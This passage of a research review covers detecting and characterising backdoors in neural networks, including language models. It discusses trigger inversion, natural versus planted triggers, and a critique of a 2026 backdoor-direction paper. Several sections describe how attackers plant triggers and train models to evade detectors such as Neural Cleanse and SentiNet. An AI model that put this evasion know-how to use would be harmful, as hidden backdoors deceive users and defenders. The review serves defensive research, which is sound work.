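The filter has two weaknesses. The copies are identical when the repair begins, so at first any perturbation that fools one also fools the other. They also remain closely related after they diverge, and ordinary perturbations often transfer even between much less similar networks. COMBAT could separate the two effects more cleanly because its second classifier had never seen poisoned data.

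A defender could instead repair a copy of the model and look for patterns that work on the original but no longer on the copy. This works only if the repair removes the backdoor and leaves the model's ordinary sensitivities in place. The first condition can fail. After Wang and colleagues retrained their BadNets models on clean images, the planted triggers still worked more than 93% of the time, so comparing these copies with the originals would have made the triggers look harmless. The same retraining cut the success rates in the two Trojaning models to 10.9% and 0%.

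The choice of repair also matters for the second condition. If the defender trains the copy to ignore the recovered pattern, the pattern will stop working whether or not anyone planted it. A general repair that makes the model more robust to all perturbations has a similar problem.

### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

The largest evaluation comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams tried to detect backdoors in models they had not seen. According to Zhu and colleagues, inversion methods won nine of the first eleven rounds. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. The main alternative, statistical analysis of a model's weights, was faster but became less reliable as models grew.

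Search time is a serious problem for object detectors, because the search has to consider many boxes as well as many classes. Reese and colleagues report that earlier methods took about 50 hours per model, while one round of the competition allowed 10 minutes. A newer method, ODSCAN, takes a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, then concentrates on those where confidence in the target class is rising. It also restricts the pattern to a polygon, so the search cannot spread faint changes over the whole image. On 594 models, ODSCAN told clean models from backdoored ones with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification.

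Ordinary adversarial patches can succeed more than half the time on clean detectors. The patterns ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, because some attackers train the detector to respond only to the exact trigger. Success rates alone therefore don't distinguish backdoored detectors from clean ones, so ODSCAN also compares the detector's confidence in the boxes.

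Some triggers do not fit the mask formula. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) notes that limiting pixel changes misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, adds that inversion has difficulty with triggers made of several parts. It also describes DeBackdoor, a more recent method for defenders with little data, whose detection accuracy was nearly perfect across several attacks and model designs.

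Researchers have also extended inversion to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. *InverTune* (2025) keeps the mask and pattern but searches in CLIP's internal representation of images. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask and limits every pixel change to 4/255. For each class, it maximises the gap between that class's score and the highest competing score, averaged over unlabelled images unrelated to the task. It therefore doesn't need clean examples of the classes, a requirement Tao and colleagues had named as a limitation of their method. But because the cap is the same for every class, a detector can no longer use the pattern's size to identify a backdoor and has to compare how well the patterns work. The low cap also prevents the search from reproducing a bright sticker exactly.

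Text is harder to search because words cannot change gradually. PICCOLO, another method from the TrojAI programme, replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities over the vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. The likely trigger words it finds may not work when inserted into a sentence, so PICCOLO also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half backdoored, it reached an AUC of around 0.9.

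Longer triggers remain difficult to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several inversion methods on language models that classify text. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some models but not others, and they did much worse with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The paper's own method was by far the best on both triggers.

BAIT, the most successful TrojAI method for models that generate text, searches for the attacker's intended answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once it sees the first word, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an answer together.

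However, BAIT depends on the attacker having chosen a fixed answer. Reese and colleagues still consider backdoors in large language models unsolved, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no specific string of words to recover.

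## Whether a pattern found by search is a backdoor: the debate from 2020 to 2026

Trigger inversion returns a pattern for every class of every classifier, even if nobody has tampered with the classifier. When the pattern is small and sends nearly all images to the class, it has the same effect as a planted trigger. Some researchers still call it an adversarial patch because nobody planted it. Others define a backdoor by its effect, regardless of how it arose. Researchers also disagree about classifiers that do contain a planted trigger. Searches find other patterns that make these classifiers predict the attacker's class, but those patterns may exploit weaknesses that clean classifiers also have.

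### Arguments for a distinction

In the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call a patch computed to work on any input a "ghost" backdoor, because it has a similar effect to a backdoor trigger but exploits a property that even a clean model has. They write that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the content of a patch depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants the model to predict a particular class.

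Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that triggers can be much smaller. They planted a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet classifier. A backdoor can also respond to something already present in the input, such as a name in a film review, so nobody has to alter the input. But when the trigger is a pattern of pixels, they consider a backdoor inferior to an adversarial patch, which achieves the same effect without changing the model.

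They describe Neural Cleanse as a search for adversarial patches that treats the small ones as triggers. To evade it, they trained a backdoored classifier to give the correct answer on the patches it finds. The planted trigger still worked on 99.9% of images, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The search nevertheless returned a larger mask than it did for a clean classifier, so a large mask does not prove that a classifier is clean.

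The freedom to choose a trigger doesn't always require tampering with the model. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *PatchBackdoor*, made unmodified classifiers respond to a plain white square. Their attacker places an optimised patch permanently in the camera's view, for example on a wall. The search for the patch p minimises

α · loss(f(x with p), f(x)) + (1 − α) · loss(f(x with p and trigger), c)

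The first part keeps the classifier's answers unchanged when the trigger is absent, and the second makes it output the attacker's class c when the trigger is present. The attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of images, counting any wrong answer as a success. Setting α = 0 removes the first part, and the search then returns an ordinary adversarial patch. The trigger is arbitrary, as in a backdoor, but it works only alongside a second pattern that depends on the model.

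### Natural backdoors

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, leave the origin of a pattern out of their definition. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a trigger that meets four conditions:

- the model is accurate on ordinary inputs;
- adding the trigger makes the model predict the target class;
- the same transformation works on most inputs from the class under attack;
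- a person would still assign the altered input to its original class.

An algorithm cannot check the last condition directly, so they limit a distance instead, such as the number of changed pixels or the L2 distance between hidden features. A natural backdoor is a trigger that meets these conditions in a normally trained model.

They downloaded 56 such models: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse program code. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found only 24, the ABS scanner found 53, and the search with paired tanh functions found 65, all of them patches. The new search also looked for faint patterns, photo filters and other changes to the whole image.

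A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made one VGG-16 classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs to a single class. The planted trigger that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. Natural triggers can therefore be smaller than planted ones, although a planted trigger can be as small as a single pixel.

In another example, natural triggers made a DenseNet-161 classifier label every tested cat image as "bird". A fixed function computed a different trigger pattern and position for each image, and each trigger covered 6% of its image.

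The table gives success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per classifier and reported the best result.

| Type of trigger | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 88.3% | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| Patch computed for each image | 83.6% | 59.1% | 98.0% |
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% | 61.3% | 99.9% |
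| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5% | 94.4% |
| Slight warping (as in WaNet) | 31.5% | 18.9% | 46.4% |

The trigger with the highest rate is the least informative, because a person might also change their answer if half of a car picture covered half of a dog picture. This trigger therefore arguably fails the fourth condition. Warping rarely worked, and Tao and colleagues conclude that this type of backdoor does not occur naturally. A strong reaction to warping would thus be better evidence of tampering than a strong reaction to a patch.

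The definition also allows the trigger to be any function of the image. Targeted PGD is such a function, so nearly every undefended classifier would have a backdoor if the definition were read literally. Tao and colleagues say that the third condition excludes perturbations made for individual inputs, and in practice they search only a few kinds of function. The VGG-16 patch clearly meets the third condition because it is a single pattern for 50,000 photographs, but the cat-to-bird triggers are closer to an ordinary attack on each image.

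Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers that worked on three classifiers at once and tried them on five others trained on the same images. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the classifiers had learned the same misleading features. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a text model's answer for about 90% of them.

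Planted and natural triggers still behave differently in some tests. The detector STRIP blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same, as it usually does with a planted trigger. With natural patches that worked on all classes, STRIP's miss rate was below 20% on only three of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use the same features as ordinary objects, so the features of the other images obscure them.

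Repair methods designed for planted backdoors also did little against natural ones. Training directly on natural patches worked better. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered the success rate of newly found patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Natural and planted triggers may be equally dangerous to someone who uses the classifier, but a repair that removes one kind can leave the other.

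### Changing the image or changing the model

Some attacks lie between the two. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, search for an altered image x and altered model weights θ together, minimising

loss(f(x), c) + λ · (change to the image) + ν · (change in the model's answers to other images)

The search alternates between a PGD step on the image and retraining the model on its original data mixed with copies of the altered image. It is an ordinary adversarial attack if the model stays fixed and a poisoning attack on that image if the image stays fixed. Using the same perturbation and target class for many images produces a backdoor.

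Pang and colleagues found that an attacker who changes the image slightly can change the model much less, and vice versa. On traffic signs, they allowed the image to change by 5% of what an adversarial attack alone would need. This removed nearly half of the side effects that poisoning alone would have on other images. The reduction is small in absolute terms, because poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27%.

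The two changes were also more effective together. On photographs of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited each change to 20% of the size it would need to succeed by itself. The average probability of the target class was about 0.25 when they changed only the image, 0.4 when they changed only the model and above 0.8 when they changed both.

They explain the saving with geometry. Poisoning pushes the decision boundary out in a bulge until it encloses the chosen image, and any other image inside the bulge also changes class. If the chosen image moves 10% of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be 10% lower. A shallow bulge then loses about 19% of its volume in three dimensions, but 47% in eleven. Images have thousands of dimensions, so this simplified model predicts an even greater saving, but the measured savings are much smaller than it predicts.

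If an attack changes both the input and the model, its effect can be planted to a greater or lesser degree. This also applies to the optimised triggers that researchers planted from 2018 on. However, most of the evidence from Pang and colleagues comes from attacks on one image at a time, and the trade-off between the two kinds of change may be less favourable for a single pattern that has to work on every image.

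### Whether robustness to perturbations also stops backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors. We would expect the reverse if triggers and perturbations exploited the same kind of sensitivity, because training a model to resist perturbations should then also protect it from backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists several other studies of this trade-off and summarises their general finding the same way.

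The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) questions how Weng and colleagues frame their result, pointing out that robust models rely on different features and so more readily learn triggers that appear on correctly labelled images of one class. On this reading, the trade-off depends on how the attacker poisons the data.

Other experiments support the narrower claim that adversarial training can prevent some backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor succeeded on 100% of test images at every level of poisoning after ordinary training, but on at most 5% after training on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD). *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that training on perturbations with a limited norm failed against patch triggers, while training on spatially altered images gave significant protection.

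A bright patch changes a few pixels by far more than a typical L-infinity budget allows, so adversarial training within that budget does not train the model to ignore it. This may explain part of the disagreement. Adversarial training may fail to remove a trigger only because the trigger exceeds the budget, so the failure does not show that triggers and perturbations work differently.

A planted pattern can also influence what a search finds. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a defence in which the model's owner plants a "trapdoor". An attacker who then searches for a perturbation may find one that resembles the trapdoor in the model's hidden features, which lets the owner recognise it. But later experiments with untargeted PGD showed that searches do not always find planted patterns.

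### One detector for both

Someone who only wants to reject dangerous images may not need to know where a pattern came from. *SentiNet* presents a detector for any small region that can take over a classifier's answer:

1. Compute a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influence the answer. Subtract parts that also support other likely classes.
2. Paste the remaining region onto clean test images and count how often the classifier gives the same answer as it did for the suspicious image.
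3. Fill the region with noise instead and measure the classifier's confidence. This shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture.
4. Raise an alarm if the two measurements are unusual compared with those for clean images.

On average, the detector caught 96.2% of attacks and accepted 95.4% of clean images, in tests that included poisoned networks, Trojaned networks and adversarial patches.

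An attacker who can change the model has a way to hide a trigger from the detector that the maker of a patch does not. An attacker who could change only the patch's pixels could alter the heatmap near the patch but could not move it elsewhere. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the classifier's training, so they added a penalty that kept its heatmap for a triggered image similar to its heatmap for the clean one. The detector then failed to locate the trigger, and the classifier lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

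### Using a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested whether other people could use a planted backdoor without its trigger. Their method combines a search with human judgement:

1. Make a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with a second network, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.
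2. Compute a large untargeted perturbation for the smoothed classifier.
3. Look for areas of dense, unusual colour in the result.
4. Crop such an area, or make a plain patch of its main colour, and paste it onto other images.

After smoothing, fine noise no longer changes the classifier's prediction, so the search has to use broader patterns. When the classifier was backdoored, these patterns often had colours from the planted trigger.

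The table compares patches made this way with the planted trigger, on classifiers for two or five ImageNet classes. All the patches were 30 × 30 pixels. The hidden-trigger attack also leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

| Backdoor attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Alternative trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
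| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the alternative triggers, because the 89.2% for the five-class BadNets classifier comes from the best of several patches, while the attacker planted only one trigger. The tests also used only 50 images for each two-class model and 200 for each five-class model.

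A user study provides stronger evidence, because it includes clean models. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, examined 50 classifiers from the TrojAI programme. The group using smoothed classifiers made patches that succeeded on 97% of images with poisoned models and 6% with clean ones. For the group using ordinary perturbations, the rates were 80% and 5%. The group using smoothing identified the poisoned models correctly 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the group using ordinary perturbations.

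These results are compatible with the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in clean models, because an optimised patch is much stronger than a plain coloured square or a crop made by hand. The cruder patches were too weak to exploit ordinary weaknesses but strong enough to activate a planted backdoor. Finding a working patch with a weak search can therefore be better evidence that a backdoor was planted than finding one with a strong search.

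The method can fail to show a clear coloured area when the trigger's colours are common in ordinary images. Sun and colleagues tried a black-and-white trigger on a classifier of pandas and aeroplanes. They saw no distinctive colours, but a crop from a larger perturbation still succeeded on 88.6% of images, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger. They did not apply the method to triggers such as warping or photo filters.

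### Following the backdoor direction

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor is a region in a model's hidden features that many patterns lead to. They planted backdoors with four kinds of trigger: a white 3 × 3 square (BadNets), a cartoon picture blended over the image at 20% strength (Blend), warping (WaNet) and the image-specific triggers of Nguyen and Tran (Input-Aware).

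To find the region, they pass clean images through the model with and without the planted trigger and record the features just before the final layer. The backdoor direction is

d = (mean triggered features − mean clean features) / length of this difference

Suppose there are two features, and the clean mean is (2, 1) and the triggered mean is (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8).

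They tested the direction by adding increasing amounts of d to the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. This confirms that the direction leads to the attacker's class. But moving the features towards those of genuine pictures of that class should also raise its probability in any model, clean or backdoored.

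Their feature-guided attack then searches for an altered image x that maximises

−loss(f(x), c) + β · (features of x · d)

within an L-infinity budget. The first term favours the attacker's class c, and the second favours features that point along d. They use up to 200 PGD steps, normally with β = 1, and call the result an alternative trigger.

On CIFAR-10, with the ResNet-18 network and the WaNet backdoor, untargeted PGD reached the attacker's class on 1.03% of images, while the guided search reached it on 100%. Abad and colleagues present this gap as the main advantage of the guided search. But untargeted PGD pushes images toward any wrong class, not specifically the attacker's. Its perturbation budget was also smaller, at 8/255 according to the appendix, compared with 32/255 for the guided search.

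Targeted PGD is a fairer comparison because it targets the same class without using d. The table gives success rates on ResNet-18 with a budget of 32/255.

| Images | Search | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted PGD | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Targeted PGD | 98.4% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 82.1% |
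| CIFAR-100 | Guided | 96.3% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Targeted PGD | 93.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 68.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Guided | 89.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 63.4% |

Targeted PGD did at least as well in all twelve cases. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it already reached 98.2%, 97.0% and 99.1% for the first three backdoors, but only 22.3% for Input-Aware. Knowing the backdoor direction therefore did not help the search reach the attacker's class.

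### The missing search on clean models

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that targeted PGD may succeed without using the backdoor, but argue that the guided search avoids this by following d. To rule out ordinary weaknesses, they stamped the planted triggers on images and tested clean models on those images. The clean models predicted the attacker's class about as often as expected by chance, and Abad and colleagues conclude that clean models have no such backdoor region.

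This shows that the clean models did not react to the planted triggers, but not how they would react to a search. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports targeted PGD or the guided search on a clean model. Abad and colleagues could have run this test on the clean models they had already trained for their accuracy comparison.

Without a comparison to clean models, the high success rates do not show that the patterns are alternative triggers. A clean CIFAR-10 model might also give a success rate near 98%, since Carlini and Wagner's best targeted attack reached the chosen class on every test image without any backdoor. In that case, the rates for backdoored models would not be evidence of the backdoor's effect. If clean models gave only 30%, most of the effect would be due to the backdoor.

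Other results raise the same doubt. The planted WaNet trigger worked on only 60.3% of CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, but the guided search worked on all of them, including those where the trigger had failed. The untargeted search reached the attacker's class much less often than the 11% expected if all nine wrong classes were equally likely. If the backdoor had made that class easy to reach from most images, the untargeted search should have reached it more often.

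Abad and colleagues describe the backdoor region in two ways, which leaves open whether a pattern found by search is a backdoor. They first describe the region as part of the set of features that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and later define it as the whole set. Under the second definition, genuine pictures of the class lie in the backdoor region, every successful targeted perturbation is an alternative trigger, and clean models have such a region too.

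They also say they prove that alternative triggers must exist, but they state no theorem. Their argument assumes that a trigger still works after small changes and that many images produce similar features. The first assumption guarantees other working patterns close to the planted trigger, much like the trigger effective radius of Zhu and colleagues, but not ones that look different from it.

Alignment with d does not always distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary perturbation towards the attacker's class. Suppose the score of that class is A + B, where genuine pictures of the class raise feature A and the planted trigger raises feature B. The direction d is then (0, 1), and a perturbation that raises only A has no alignment with it, so the measure separates the two. But if poisoned training has linked the trigger to feature A, d is (1, 0), and an ordinary perturbation towards the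 class aligns with it perfectly. Abad and colleagues found that perturbations from the guided search aligned with d more than those from targeted PGD, which is expected because the guided search rewards alignment. They do not compare d with the direction of genuine pictures of the class.

The alternative triggers are also computed separately for each image, whereas three of the four planted triggers apply a fixed rule. A budget of 32/255 is an eighth of the full brightness range and about three times the usual budget for universal perturbations. Abad and colleagues say that universal alternative triggers would be the strongest evidence of a stable backdoor region, but leave them to future work.

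### After the repair

Abad and colleagues claim that repair removes the trigger but leaves the backdoor. They tested two repair methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons in ways that expose backdoor behaviour. NAD trains the model to focus on the same parts of the image as a clean model.

| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
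|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The planted triggers stopped working on most images, but the guided search still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues infer that the backdoor region survived. The results fit equally well if the repairs removed the backdoor and the search exploited unrelated weaknesses. Tao and colleagues had found that NAD hardly removes natural backdoors from clean models, so the search could succeed after NAD even if nothing of the planted backdoor remained.

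The budget for these tests is unclear. The main text gives 32/255 for the guided search, but the appendix lists 8/255 as the default, and the repair results do not specify either. The larger budget seems more likely, because targeted PGD at 8/255 reached only 22.3% on the Input-Aware model before any repair, and 85.0% at the same budget would mean that NAD had made the model far easier to attack.

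Abad and colleagues also retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled images containing alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the triggers still succeeded on more than 95% of images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and triggers found by new searches succeeded about as often. They take this as evidence that a broad backdoor region remains intact. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that a clean network retrained on universal perturbations was still vulnerable to new ones, so this persistence also occurs without a backdoor.

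### Tests that could separate planted from natural sensitivity

The most direct test is to repeat the search, with the same target class, budget and number of steps, on several clean models with the same design and training images. If the search succeeds on 98% of images with backdoored models and 97% with clean ones, the backdoor adds one percentage point. Rates this close to 100% could hide a difference, so the comparison should include smaller budgets or measure the smallest budget that works on half of the images.

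The same comparison would help show whether any of a backdoor remains after a repair. If the repaired model is as easy to attack as a clean model retrained in the same way, there is no sign that the backdoor survived. Some planted sensitivity probably remains if the repaired model is much easier to attack, but only when the attack pushes inputs towards the attacker's class.

Researchers should also vary the target class. Abad and colleagues always planted the backdoor for class 0, but some classes are naturally easier to reach than others, as Karmon and colleagues found with patches. Planting backdoors for different classes in different models, then searching for every class in each model, would separate the effect of the backdoor from these natural differences.

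Another test is to search for one pattern that works on many images and try it on clean models, as Huynh and colleagues did with their triggers. If the pattern fails on the clean models, the result is harder to interpret than if it works, because ordinary perturbations do not always transfer between networks. Researchers would need to know how often a pattern found on one clean model works on another. Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors mostly transferred at rates above 70%, so a pattern that works on nearly all images for one model but on none for several similar clean models would be suspicious.

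To test whether a pattern uses the planted mechanism, researchers could also remove the backdoor direction during classification. For features z and mean clean features μ, this means replacing z with

z − ((z − μ) · d)d

If an alternative trigger depends on d, it should stop working, while ordinary perturbations towards other classes should mostly still work. The test would also need genuine pictures of the attacker's class. If the model no longer classifies those correctly either, d contains features that the class normally uses, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

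These tests can also measure how much of a pattern's effect is planted, but for the same backdoor the result depends on which pattern the search returns. The best L-infinity pattern for the poisoned four-pixel score raises the clean score about a fifth as much, so about 80% of its effect is planted. For a pattern that changes only the fourth pixel, the planted share is 97.5%.
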